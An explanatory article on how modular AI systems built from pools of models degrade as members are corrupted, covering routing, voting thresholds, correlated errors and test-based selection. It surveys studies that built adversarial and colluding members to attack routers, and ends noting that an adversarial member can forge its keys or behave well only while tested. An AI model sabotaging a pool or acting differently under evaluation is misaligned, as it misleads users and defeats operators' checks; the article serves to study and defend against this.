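# How modular AI systems degrade as their component models are corrupted, and why performance can hold up until a threshold

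## What a modular AI system is and how its members can fail

A modular AI system answers questions with a collection of separate models instead of one large model. The collection is called the pool, and each complete model in it is a member. Running every member on every question is slow and expensive, so most systems run only a few. A part called the selector, which much of the literature calls a router, picks which members answer. When several members answer, a rule called the combiner turns their answers into one.

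The members may come from different developers, and some may not work. An upload may have failed, a round of training may have gone wrong, or an outsider may have built a model to do damage. The system's performance may barely drop until the number of such members reaches some threshold, or it may start falling with the first one. The outcome depends heavily on the selector and the combiner.

### One query from start to finish

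Suppose a system has a pool of 100 language models, eight of them with extra training in medicine, and a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with the blood thinner warfarin. Many systems first compute an embedding of the question, which is a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The selector compares this embedding with stored information about the members and picks *k* of them, say five, called the consulted set. Each of these members answers the question, and the combiner returns a single output, such as the answer that most of the five gave. If *k* = 1, the one member's answer goes straight to the user.

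For the case *k* = 1, *Breaking the Tie* (2026) puts the selector's task in one line. Given a query *x* and a pool *P*, the best member is

$$M^* = \arg\max_{M \in P} U(x, M)$$

where *U*(*x*, *M*) is the expected usefulness of *M*'s answer to *x*, measured for example by the quality of the response or by how well the member's field matches the question. The trouble is that nobody knows *U* before the member has answered. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, treat the router as a layer separate from the models it chooses among, and many of the routers they survey choose before any model has produced a word. Such a selector maximises an estimate of *U*. The estimate can be wrong, and somebody can also make it wrong on purpose.

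Designers can get the estimate in several ways. Similarity-based routers, as *RouteJudge* (2026) describes them, compare the query's embedding with earlier examples on which the models' performance is known. In prompt routing, a cruder method, a language model reads a short description of each member and picks the best fit. A cascade postpones part of the choice by trying a cheap model first and calling a stronger one only if the first answer looks inadequate.

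An ensemble, in the strict sense, does without selection and runs all its *N* members on each query. Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts*, define the combiner for language models as a weighted average of the members' probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word):

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \, p_i(x_t \mid x_{<t}), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1.$$

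Even with equal weights, combining ten specialised variants of one small model gave better results than a single variant trained on all the tasks at once, though each query requires *N* runs. The formula also shows how a combiner limits damage, since a bad member with weight 1/10 can shift any probability by at most 0.1.

Unlike a pool of separately trained models, a mixture of experts is a single neural network. Some of its layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small gating component sends each token through a few of them. One organisation usually trains the experts and the gate together. An expert receives and outputs internal activations, so it cannot answer a question on its own, whereas a pool member is a complete model that an operator can test, replace or remove by itself. There are also hybrids, such as FlexOlmo, which lets several organisations contribute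 expert modules to a shared network.

### Systems built from many parties' models

If one company trains and hosts every member, a bad member is mostly a quality-control problem. The problem gets harder when members come from people the operator doesn't know. Several groups of researchers want systems of this kind.

*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes "expert orchestration", in which the experts are whole models. Most of the paper's authors work at Martian, a model-routing company. The system would draw on thousands of existing models. Independent "judge" models score each one on qualities that users care about, such as factual accuracy, legality or freedom from bias. Routers then use those scores, the user's preferences and each model's cost and speed to send a query to the right specialist. A router may also split a request into steps, with one model drafting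 a plan, another reviewing it and specialists carrying it out.

The case for the proposal is partly economic, because a small developer could win users by being the best at one thing without having to match a general-purpose model everywhere. It is also partly about safety, because no single model would control a whole task and operators could replace an untrustworthy one. Replacing untrustworthy models requires judges that can identify them. Quirke and colleagues cite evidence that a router is only as good as its judge, and they list rating a new model with little track record as an open problem. The objections they answer do not include sabotage by a contributor.

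In *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a prototype. They approached 236 researchers, obtained 61 models, kept the 32 that did best on a screening test, and tested them under 14 collaboration schemes. The models average 5.3 billion parameters. The best schemes beat Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with more than twice the parameters of all 32 combined, by 17% on average. Prompt routing needs two model calls per query regardless of pool size, while a scheme in which every member answers and then revises after reading the others' answers needs 65 calls with 32 members. Prompt routing tended to perform worse in larger pools because the right member was harder to find.

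Contributors can join this system just by consenting to the use of a model that is already public, and Feng and colleagues count almost three million open models on the hosting site Hugging Face. An operator drawing from a pool that large cannot know how each model was made.

### How a member goes wrong

Failures differ in how much harm they do and how hard they are to notice. The mildest is a missing member, which returns nothing, usually because a server or network connection is down. The rest of the system can detect the absence and continue working. *Mixture of Thoughts* (2025), which links several language models through added interaction layers, tested this by removing each of its seven models in turn without retraining the router. Accuracy stayed high, which the paper attributes to the system consulting several models per query.

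An untrained member gives answers, but they carry no information. A model can have random weights because its upload broke or because a contributor registered an entry and never trained it. On a multiple-choice test with four options, such a member scores about 25%. When it writes free text, it produces gibberish, which even a simple check will catch. Two untrained members agree on a wrong answer only by chance.

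A weak member has learned something, though less than its place in the pool requires. The typical cause is a bad fine-tune, that is, extra training on data so poor or so narrow that the model lost skills it used to have. Taken alone, a weak member is more accurate than an untrained one. It belongs further up the scale because its answers look normal and because its mistakes are less random, so that several weak models may well fall for the same plausible error. (The border with sound members is a matter of convention, since sound members make mistakes too.)

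A pool of models can gain weak members simply by growing. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *You're Hired*, assembled teams of four from pools of up to 32 models and found that random teams did markedly worse when the pool was largest, which they attribute to weaker candidates in the bigger pool. On grade-school mathematics problems, random teams from the pool of 32 scored about 50% under prompt routing, give or take 24 points depending on which models were drawn, while the best single model in that pool scored 83%.

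An adversarial member produces outputs intended to do harm. The older term in distributed computing is Byzantine, after an allegory about generals who must agree on an attack while some of them are traitors. In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) made such members in four ways: with hostile instructions in the prompt, by adding a "malicious" direction to the model's internal activations, by fine-tuning on wrong and unsafe answers, and by reinforcement learning with the reward reversed. They then added one of these to a pool of five sound models. Hostile prompts lowered the routing systems' performance by only about 3% on average. The other methods did more damage, and in the worst case one bad model in six reduced a router's average performance by 35%. A system in which the models debate their answers lost at most 5%.

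Members that collude are the worst case. One party can submit many models under different names and have them all give the same false answer. Yang and colleagues found that, with the size of the pool fixed, malicious models did more damage when they were alike than when they varied, which hints at why collusion matters. Identical false answers add up in a vote, rather than partly cancelling out as different ones do. Members can also give the same wrong answer without anyone planning it, because models that descend from the same base model can share a flaw. The combiner then receives several copies of one error that look like independent agreement.

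### The degradation curve

The degradation curve plots a system's performance against the corrupted fraction *f*, the share of the whole pool that is untrained, broken or hostile. It starts at *f* = 0 with the performance of the sound pool and ends at *f* = 1, where no sound member is left. The shape of the curve between these points can vary greatly from one system to the next.

In the simplest case, performance falls in a straight line as more members go bad. Suppose the selector picks one member at random, and sound members are right 80% of the time and untrained ones 25%. Each further tenth of the pool that goes bad then lowers accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. Cao and colleagues replaced between one and six members of a real ten-model pool with misaligned models whose descriptions looked harmless, and counted how many sound models ended up in a team of four. With random picking, the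 expected share of sound models falls in a straight line, from 90% with one bad model to 40% with six. Selection by the models' descriptions stayed close to that line. A selector that interviewed each candidate over several turns and ranked the results stayed furthest above it. These results measure the makeup of the team, and answer quality follows the same line only if each pick counts separately.

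In other systems, performance hardly changes as *f* grows, then falls steeply once *f* reaches a critical fraction. A majority vote among all members is the textbook case. If sound members are always right, corrupted members have no effect on the outcome until they make up half the pool, at which point performance collapses. Spare members can also produce a plateau, for reasons of simple probability.

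The third shape is an immediate collapse, in which the first few bad members cause most of the loss in accuracy. Feng and colleagues replaced two of eight models with malicious ones. Under prompt routing, accuracy dropped from 65% to 19% on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and from 86% to 46% on a set of school science questions. Two schemes that combine the members' answers lost almost no accuracy on either test. These results cover only *f* = 0 and *f* = 0.25, so the shape of the curve between them is unknown. But picking a model at random could have lost at most a quarter of its accuracy, even if the malicious models were never right, while prompt routing lost 71% of its accuracy on TruthfulQA.

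### Corruption in the pool and corruption in the consulted set

That drop occurred because prompt routing sent between 82% and 93% of the queries to the bad models, which made up 25% of the pool.

The corrupted fraction *f* is measured over the whole pool, while the consulted share is the corrupted fraction of the *k* members that answer a given query. Only the consulted share directly affects what the combiner receives. If 20 members of the earlier pool of 100 are corrupted and *k* = 5, a selector that picks at random will consult one corrupted member on average, so the consulted share matches *f* on average. If the selector reliably prefers sound members, the consulted share is zero. If something about the corrupted members makes the selector favor them, all five may be corrupted.

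Another experiment by Feng and colleagues shows how little *f* can matter once selection has gone wrong. They gave a model with a fixed set of opinions one of the eight places in a pool and measured how far the system's stated opinions moved towards that model's. Under prompt routing, the system's opinions moved all the way. Giving copies of the model six more places made no further difference.

The two quantities can differ widely. In a pool of 100 members, a majority vote of five fails if three of the votes are corrupt and agree, so an attacker who can get three particular members selected needs to corrupt only 3% of the pool. If 95 of the members are worthless, the system can still give good answers when the selector picks the other five and they perform well on the subject.

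That last condition depends on the kind of question. The redundancy, *r*, for medical queries is the number of pool members with medical training, which is eight in the example. If those eight are the corrupted ones, *f* is only 0.08 and the system's average score may barely drop, but no uncorrupted specialist is left to answer the question about warfarin. If the eight failures are instead spread at random across the pool, most likely seven or all eight of the medical models still work.

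## Why redundancy gives a plateau and then a collapse

Only one of the eight medical members has to be working to answer a question about warfarin. If members are corrupted at random, a system that can identify the working ones can lose many members before it loses the last medical one, so its degradation curve stays flat over a wide range of corruption. A system that can't identify them doesn't get this benefit from the same eight members.

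The curves are easiest to derive by assuming that sound members are always right, corrupted members are always wrong, and each member is corrupted independently with probability *f*. None of these assumptions holds for real members, which changes the curves considerably, but the simplified versions still show why there is a plateau.

### Three ways to use the same pool

Suppose first that the selector picks one member at random. The system is then right with probability 1 − *f*, which gives the straight line already described, with no threshold. A pool of 1,000 does no better than a pool of ten, because only the selected member affects the answer.

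At the other extreme is a selector that always finds a sound member if one exists. (How a selector could recognise one is a hard problem in its own right.) With *r* members able to answer a given kind of question, the system fails only when all *r* are corrupted:

$$P(\text{failure}) = f^{\,r}$$

For *r* = 10, the chance of failure is 0.001 when half the pool is corrupted, 0.11 at *f* = 0.8 and 0.35 at *f* = 0.9. The system still succeeds half the time at

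$$f_{1/2} = 2^{-1/r} \approx 1 - \frac{0.69}{r},$$

which is about 0.93 for *r* = 10. (If exactly 90 members of a pool of 100 are bad, instead of each being bad with probability 0.9, the 0.35 becomes 0.33. The difference is small in any pool of reasonable size.)

Performance plateaus because at least one specialist is likely to still work. On average, *r*(1 − *f*) of them do. With ten specialists and *f* = 0.5, that average is five, and it is very unlikely that none work. Performance drops quickly once the expected number of working specialists gets close to one, and near *f* = 1 the curve is *r* times as steep as the straight line.

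Extra specialists lengthen the plateau, though the gains eventually shrink. If failure on 1% of queries is acceptable, the system can tolerate a corrupted fraction of 10% with two specialists per subject, 40% with five, 63% with ten and 79% with twenty. With a single specialist there is no plateau, because the failure rate is *f* itself. A real pool covers some subjects better than others, so its overall curve is an average of the curves for each subject, weighted by their share of queries. If half the queries fall in subjects with ten specialists and half in subjects with one, a system with a perfect selector is right about 75% of the time at *f* = 0.5. Nearly all of its failures are in the subjects with one specialist, which can't be seen from the overall score.

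The third system draws *k* members at random and takes a majority vote. It needs no ability to tell good members from bad ones. For odd *k*, corrupted members hold the majority with probability

$$P(\text{corrupted majority}) = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j} f^{\,j} (1-f)^{k-j}.$$

At *f* = 0.3 this comes to 0.16 for five votes and about 0.02 for 25. The table gives the chance of a correct answer under all three arrangements.

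| Corrupted fraction *f* | One member at random | Perfect selector, *r* = 10 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | over 99.9% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 70% | over 99.9% | 84% | 98% |
| 0.4 | 60% | over 99.9% | 68% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.9% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 99.4% | 32% | 15% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 89% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 65% | 1% | under 0.1% |

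Accuracy is 50% at *f* = 0.5 with either five or 25 votes, but it falls much faster with 25. With five votes, accuracy drops from 90% to 10% as *f* goes from about 0.25 to 0.75. With 25 votes, the same drop happens between about 0.38 and 0.62. The drop is steeper because the outcome depends only on whether more than half the sample is corrupted, and a larger sample's corrupted share tends to be closer to the pool's. The width of the drop shrinks roughly as 1/√*k*, so four times as many votes make it about twice as steep. If the whole pool votes, accuracy drops all at once at *f* = 0.5.

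Once more than half the members are corrupted, voting is less accurate than picking one member at random. At *f* = 0.8, a random member is right 20% of the time, while a majority vote of 25 is almost never right. A perfect selector is still right 89% of the time because it needs only one sound member, while the vote needs more than half. Much of the value of a modular system therefore depends on how close a real selector can get to a perfect one.

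The voting columns are a case of the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, and each voter is independently right with probability *p*. As the group grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 if *p* is above one half and 0 if *p* is below it. In the second case, the best jury is a single voter. Here *p* is 1 − *f*. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's assumptions: voters are equally competent, better than chance and independent, and each picks exactly one of two options. A pool with corrupted members can still meet the first assumption if the voters are drawn at random, since before the draw every vote has the same chance of being right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* reviews later versions with more realistic premises. For a pool of AI models, the two-option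 and independence assumptions matter most.

### Guessers, liars and colluders

With more than two options, the damage depends on how the corrupted members behave as well as on how many there are. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic democracy*, extended the jury theorem to plurality voting, where the answer with the most votes wins even without a majority. In a large enough vote, the right answer wins as long as each voter is more likely to pick it than any other single option, even if each voter is wrong most of the time.

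Suppose a question has four options, and sound members choose the right one 80% of the time and spread their mistakes evenly over the other three. Each wrong answer gets about 6.7% of the sound members' votes, so the right answer leads each wrong one by 0.8 − 0.067 = 0.733 of those votes. Sound members make up 1 − *f* of the voters, so this lead is 0.733(1 − *f*) of the total vote.

If the corrupted members collude, they all back the same wrong answer and add *f* to its share. In a large vote they win when

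$$f > 0.733\,(1-f), \qquad \text{that is, when } f > \frac{0.733}{1.733} \approx 0.42.$$

In general, the threshold is *f*\* = *d*/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the lead among the sound members. It reaches one half only if sound members never make mistakes. It is 0.32 if they are right 60% of the time and 0.25 if they are right half the time. Sabotaging a hard question therefore takes fewer bad members than sabotaging an easy one.

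Corrupted models do much less damage if they don't coordinate. If each one picks a wrong answer at random, every wrong answer gains only *f*/3, and the right answer stays ahead until *f* is about 0.69. Coordinating on one wrong answer lowers the share of the pool that attackers need to corrupt from about 69% to 42%.

Untrained members who guess at random do even less harm. Each option gets a quarter of their votes on average, so their guesses favor no answer. The right answer's expected lead over each wrong one is 0.733(1 − *f*), which stays positive for every *f* below 1. At *f* = 0.9, a randomly drawn voter is right about 30% of the time, but each wrong answer gets about 23% of the votes, so the right one should still come first.

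The guesses cancel exactly only on average, so in any real vote the right answer's lead has to stand out from the noise. The lead grows in proportion to the number of votes *n* and the noise in proportion to √*n*, so the number of votes needed grows as 1/(1 − *f*)². When the lead over a given rival is twice its standard deviation, the right answer wins well over nine times in ten. Reaching that point takes about 16 votes at *f* = 0.5, 100 at 0.8, 400 at 0.9 and 1,500 at 0.95.

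So a pool of fixed size has a threshold even against guessers, though it comes late. With ten sound members and 90 guessers all voting, the right answer leads each rival by about seven votes on average, and chance alone easily moves the gap between two options by that much. For the vote to stay reliable with more guessers, the operator needs more voters or a selector that removes some guessers first.

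These thresholds are for a plurality vote over fixed options. Other combiners, such as the median of numerical outputs, have thresholds of their own.

### When members fail together

The formula *f*ʳ is correct only if the members are corrupted independently. Suppose ten medical specialists are fine-tunes of just two base models, and the corruption affects the base models. The chance of losing all ten is then *f*², the same as for two independent specialists. At *f* = 0.5 that is 0.25, compared with 0.001 under the original formula.

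Even rare shared failures lower the plateau. Suppose a common cause makes every specialist fail at once on 2% of queries, and that otherwise each fails independently with probability *f*. The chance that all *r* specialists fail is then 0.02 + 0.98*f*ʳ. Adding specialists shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged. With ten specialists and *f* = 0.5, total failure is about 20 times as likely as it would be if all failures were independent.

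Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measured how a common origin produces common weaknesses. Their measure is the smallest number of distinct attacks (slightly altered inputs that make a model go wrong) that together compromise a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the pool's size. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, they took 20 image classifiers of varied design and trained them further on labels produced by a single teacher model. Afterwards, it took noticeably fewer distinct attacks to compromise 85% of the pool. Attacks on individual classifiers succeeded about as often as before, so testing each one separately would have missed the problem.

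Pools of language models trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 or a Claude Opus model also scored as less robust than their parent pools, though the scores are estimates because the search for attacks is approximate. In a modular system, an attacker who finds one input that works against many models can make many sound members fail on it at once, without having contributed a model. For that query, the effective corrupted fraction jumps from near zero to most of the pool.

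Shared mistakes also weaken voting among sound members. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, proved bounds for majority votes with and without independence. A Rashomon set is a collection of different models that perform almost equally well on the same task. Let *p*, below one half, be the most that any one member can fail under an attack. If the failures are independent, the majority of *k* members fails with probability at most

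$$e^{-k D_{KL}(\frac{1}{2}\|p)} = \left(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^{k}.$$

For *p* = 0.2 this is 0.8ᵏ, or less than 0.4% with 25 members, and it keeps falling exponentially as members join. If the failures of any two members have a correlation of up to *ρ*, the bound becomes

$$\frac{v}{v + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}-p\right)^2}, \qquad \text{where } v = p(1-p)\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

Adding members shrinks only the part of *v* that is divided by *k*, so the bound eventually levels off. For *p* = 0.2 and a correlation of only 0.1, it settles at about 15% however many members vote, though the true failure rate may be much lower because this is an upper bound. At a correlation of 0.5 it settles at 47%, which is too high to show that voting is more reliable than a single member with a 20% failure rate.

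A more specific model gives the actual limit. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, give each voter a hidden score made of two parts, one common to all voters and one private to each. The vote depends on whether the score falls below a cutoff. Adding voters averages out the private parts and leaves the common part untouched. If each voter is right with probability *p* above one half, and the hidden scores have correlation *ρ*, the error of an infinitely large majority is

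$$\varepsilon_\infty = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for language models. As *ρ* approaches zero the error vanishes, as Condorcet's theorem predicts. As *ρ* approaches one, the vote becomes no better than a single member.

Li and Hai then measured the correlations. They had 28 language models cast 174,384 votes on four kinds of yes-or-no task: checking claims against evidence, checking solutions to mathematics problems, reviewing code, and telling true answers from popular misconceptions. Repeated answers from the same model had a median correlation of 1.00, so asking one model three times and taking the majority gained almost nothing. For open-weight models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.6. If each member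 is 80% accurate and the correlation is 0.6, a majority vote among infinitely many members is wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one member. Across the range of correlations Li and Hai observed between families, excluding the extremes, voting leaves between 21% and 90% of a single member's error.

They also tested the independence assumption by estimating each model's error rates on half of the test items and predicting the losses of committees on the other half. Predictions that assumed independence had an *R*² of 0.840, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Adding the measured correlations raised it to 0.967. Assuming independence gives a fair first estimate, but it makes committees look safer than they are.

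Buying models from different developers adds less redundancy than the number of developers suggests, because the models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one multiple-choice leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time expected by chance. On another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models made more similar errors when they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were more accurate. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

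Forecasting shows a similar pattern, though the size of the effect is harder to judge. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about real events had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Some of this correlation arises because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. The outcome is the same for every model, so even unrelated forecasters would miss together when something unlikely happened. Shared training data is another plausible cause, which the paper discusses.

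This changes the shape of the degradation curve, including under collusion. The threshold of 0.42 assumed that 80% of the sound members are right on every question. Suppose instead that 95% of them are right on the easy questions, which make up 70% of the total, and 45% on the hard ones. The average is still 80%. With errors spread evenly over the wrong answers, the colluders' answer now wins on the hard questions at *f* = 0.21 and on the easy ones at 0.48. Accuracy therefore falls in two steps instead of one, the first at half the earlier threshold. With many levels of difficulty, the steps would merge into a gradual decline.

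Fewer colluders are needed if the mistakes cluster. An agreement rate of 60% roughly corresponds to three quarters of the mistaken members choosing the same wrong answer and the rest splitting evenly. On the hard questions, the right answer would then have 45% of the sound votes and the popular mistake about 41%, so colluders who back that mistake need less than 4% of the pool to win. An attacker who knows which misconceptions language models tend to share can swing the vote with very few models, because sound members supply most of the votes for the wrong answer.

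### The ceiling set by shared failure

A system that returns one member's answer, whether it chooses by routing, voting or a cascade, cannot be right on a question that every member gets wrong. If *β* is the share of such questions, the system's accuracy is at most 1 − *β*, which a perfect selector reaches. Under the simplest assumptions *β* is *f*ʳ, and if sound members are independently right 80% of the time it is (0.2 + 0.8*f*)ʳ. For *r* = 10, the second formula gives a maximum accuracy of 99.4% when half the pool is corrupted and 83% when four fifths are. This limit doesn't apply to a system whose members write new answers after reading each other's, because a new answer may be one that no member gave at first.

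The correlations between pairs of members are not enough to determine *β*. For example, three models might each be wrong half the time, with any two of them wrong together a quarter of the time. If their errors are fully independent, all three are wrong on one question in eight. But the same pairwise figures can also arise when the number of wrong models is always odd, in which case all three are wrong on one question in four, or always even, in which case they never all fail together. The only reliable way to find *β* is to grade every member on the same questions and count those that all of them miss.

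*When every model is wrong at once, no ensemble can win* (2026) did this with 67 current models from 21 providers. The first version, in June, reported that all 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, which would have limited an ensemble's accuracy to about 95%. An audit later traced all 17 to the evaluation, so the corrected count is zero. Sixteen had defective grading, such as a reference answer in a form that no response could match, and the other involved an answer that had been cut off. In the audited sets of harder mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming, there was also no problem that every model failed. Among 124 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, there was one, which reviewers judged ambiguous.

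The false result shows that defective grading looks just like a shared blind spot. All the models appear to fail on the same items, and the apparent excess of joint failures over what pairwise correlation predicts grows with pool size. In a modular system that relies on automatic judges, one bad reference answer could make a whole pool of sound models look corrupted on the same question.

Even a nearly worthless pool of models can have a ceiling near 100%. If 67 untrained models guess at random on a question with four options, the chance that all of them are wrong is 0.75⁶⁷, or about four in a billion. At least one model almost always guesses right, so the ceiling is practically 100%, but no selector could tell which model is right. Free-form mathematics is a better test because lucky guesses are rare. On MATH-500, a benchmark of such problems, the best single model scored 98.8%, so even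 a perfect choice among all 67 models would have added only 1.2 percentage points in the sample.

These results come from pools without deliberate corruption, and they put the start of the curve near the top. The study concludes that the main limit on combining models in such a pool is knowing which one to trust on a given question. Corrupted members make that harder well before they substantially lower the chance that at least one member is right. If half of a pool of ten specialists with 80% accuracy is corrupted, at least one member still has the right answer more than 99% of the time, but a member picked at random is right only 40% of the time.

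## How retrieval-based selection keeps bad members out of the answer

A selector can avoid most bad members before any of them answers the user's question if it already has the right information about each one. Retrieval-based selection stores this information as entries called keys and looks up the keys closest to each new query. Some systems make the keys from samples of each member's training data, while others store how well each member did on test questions. Both can find a medical model for a medical question, but only test results show whether the model works.

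### Keys made from training data

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) describe an early system of this kind, Retrieval-of-Experts, in *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning*. They froze a language model with 3 billion parameters and trained 296 small add-ons called adapters, each on a single task. The base model with one adapter attached acts as one member.

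To build the store of keys, they drew 100 training items at random for each member and ran them through a separate embedding model. Each embedding became a key, filed under the member whose training data it came from, for 29,600 keys in total. When a new task arrived, they took 32 of its questions, without answers, and embedded them in the same way. For each question they found the closest key, meaning the one with the largest inner product (a standard measure of how well two lists of numbers line up). The member whose keys came up most often got the whole task:

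$$m^* = \arg\max_m \sum_{q=1}^{32} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\,\text{the key closest to } x_q \text{ belongs to } m\,\right].$$

Counting matches over 32 questions reduces the effect of stray ones, but it requires a batch of similar questions at once, which Jang and colleagues list as a limitation. A chat service that receives one question about warfarin would have to rely on one lookup.

The method is good at recognising subjects. On tasks that the members had trained on, it found a member from the right dataset 280 times out of 296. On 11 datasets that no member had seen, its average accuracy was 53.5%, compared with 51.4% for a model of the same size trained on all the tasks together. Sending each dataset to its best member would have given 63.4%. Sending everything to one member, trained on commonsense reading questions, would have given 54.6%, slightly more than retrieval. The gap was wider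 on eight text-generation tasks, where retrieval averaged 32.6 points and a single member trained to summarise dialogues averaged 44.8. Jang and colleagues could identify those two members only in hindsight, but the comparison shows that similarity of subject is a weak guide to which member will do well on a new task.

It is no guide at all to whether a member works. The keys come from the training data and the embedding model, and the member itself plays no part in making them. If a contributor registers 100 sample items and never trains the adapter, or if the adapter's file breaks, the keys stay exactly as they were and the selector picks that member as often as before. (Jang and colleagues had only working members, so they did not test this, but it follows from how they built the keys.)

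Suppose a pool has ten medical members and each is untrained with probability *f*. Subject keys route the warfarin question to one of the ten, and the system never tries the other nine. The chosen member works with probability 1 − *f*, so the degradation curve is the same straight line as for a random pick among the ten.

Later systems depend less on training data. LoraRetriever, as Moslem and Kelleher describe it, still embeds each adapter using a few samples of its training data. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) instead represents each task by a small validation set. Its selector finds the tasks most similar to the query and combines the adapters matched to them. It reached 101.2% of an oracle baseline's performance when the pool held adapters for the query's task, and it still worked in a noisy pool of more than 1,500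 adapters. An operator who uses validation sets doesn't have to trust a contributor's account of the training data. Validation sets also usually include correct answers, so the operator can use them to grade the adapters.

### Keys made from test scores

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) build a selector on such grades in *The Avengers*. Before the system goes into use, they embed a large set of questions with known answers and sort them into 64 clusters of similar questions. Every member answers all of them, and the system records each member's score in each cluster. When a query *x* arrives, the selector embeds it, finds the nearest cluster *c*(*x*), and picks the member with the highest score there:

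$$m^*(x) = \arg\max_m \; s_{m,\,c(x)}.$$

The chosen member then answers ten times, and the system returns the most common answer. This selector can work on a single query because the averaging over many questions is done beforehand.

With ten open models of about 7 billion parameters each, the system beat GPT-4.1, OpenAI's flagship of April 2025, on average across 15 datasets. An earlier version of the paper, by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), gives averages of 70.5 points for the system and 69.2 for GPT-4.1. The best single member scored 60.9, a random pick from the same ten scored 49.8, and choosing the best member for every question in hindsight would have scored 83.7. The selector therefore achieved about 61% of the possible gain over random choice. The random picks and single members also got ten tries per question, so the extra attempts don't explain this gain. Much of the lead over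 GPT-4.1 does come from those attempts, since without them the system scored nearly eight points lower on the tasks other than coding.

The system scored 74.4 on five datasets held back to test generalisation, compared with 68.0 for the best single member. Retrieval by subject had done slightly worse than the best single member on new tasks.

A model can score well on a subject far from the one it was trained for. The selector sent about half the questions in a school science test to Fin-R1, a model trained for finance. Fin-R1 was among the best of the ten models on that test, with 91.9% correct, but a key made from its training data would have been a poor match for a question about photosynthesis.

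The same scores can keep bad members out of the pool altogether. Wang and colleagues ranked 22 candidates within each cluster and kept the ten with the largest sums of 1/rank over all clusters. An untrained candidate would rank last in nearly all 64 clusters and score about 64/22, or 2.9. A specialist that ranked first in ten clusters and last in the other 54 would score 12.5. The formula therefore drops candidates that are weak everywhere as long as better ones are available, even if those are good at only a few things.

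Scoring a new member takes fairly little work, because the member only has to answer the existing test questions. *Federate the Router* (2026) tested this with a similar clustering method spread over several clients. It withheld three models at first and added them later, scoring each on 10% of every client's prompts. Adding them improved the trade-off between accuracy and cost without retraining the router.

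### What a short test can catch

Even 20 questions are enough to separate guessers from sound members. If each question has four options, a guesser gets 5 right on average, and a sound member with 80% accuracy gets 16. With a pass mark of 12, the chance that a guesser passes is

$$\sum_{j=12}^{20}\binom{20}{j}\,0.25^{\,j}\,0.75^{\,20-j} \approx 0.0009,$$

or about 0.1%. A sound member fails about 1% of the time. In a pool where 90% of the members are guessers, fewer than 1% of those that pass are guessers.

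This is almost enough to match the perfect selector, with its failure rate of *f*ʳ. Suppose again that there are ten specialists, and that the selector picks at random among those that passed. A member is sound and passes with probability *a* = 0.99(1 − *f*), and it is a guesser and passes with probability *b* = 0.0009*f*. The query reaches a sound member with probability

$$\left[1-(1-a-b)^{10}\right]\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

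At *f* = 0.5 this is 99.8%, compared with 99.9% for a perfect selector and 50% with subject keys. At *f* = 0.9 it is about 64.5%, compared with 65.1% for a perfect selector and 10% with subject keys. Using 20 questions per member therefore recovers nearly all of the plateau.

The test is much worse at catching weak members. A member that gets half of such questions right passes a quarter of the time. Telling 80% accuracy from 75% takes several hundred questions, all from the subject being tested, because an average over many subjects can hide a failure in one of them. In systems that sort questions into clusters, using more clusters describes each member's strengths more finely but leaves fewer test questions in each cluster. When Wang and colleagues varied the number of clusters from 1 to 10,000, the system beat GPT-4.1 with anywhere from roughly 14 to 140 clusters.

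Very large pools need a harder test. If an operator gave the 20 questions to three million guessers, about the number of open models on Hugging Face, some 2,800 would pass. With 40 questions and a pass mark of 24, only eight or nine would. Ranking the members that pass also helps, since a sound member with 16 points will usually rank above a lucky guesser with 12. But ranking can't replace the pass mark, because it always puts some member first, even when every member is guessing, whereas a pass mark lets the system report that no member is suitable.

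All these figures are for failures without intent. An adversarial member can forge its keys, or behave well only while somebody is testing it.

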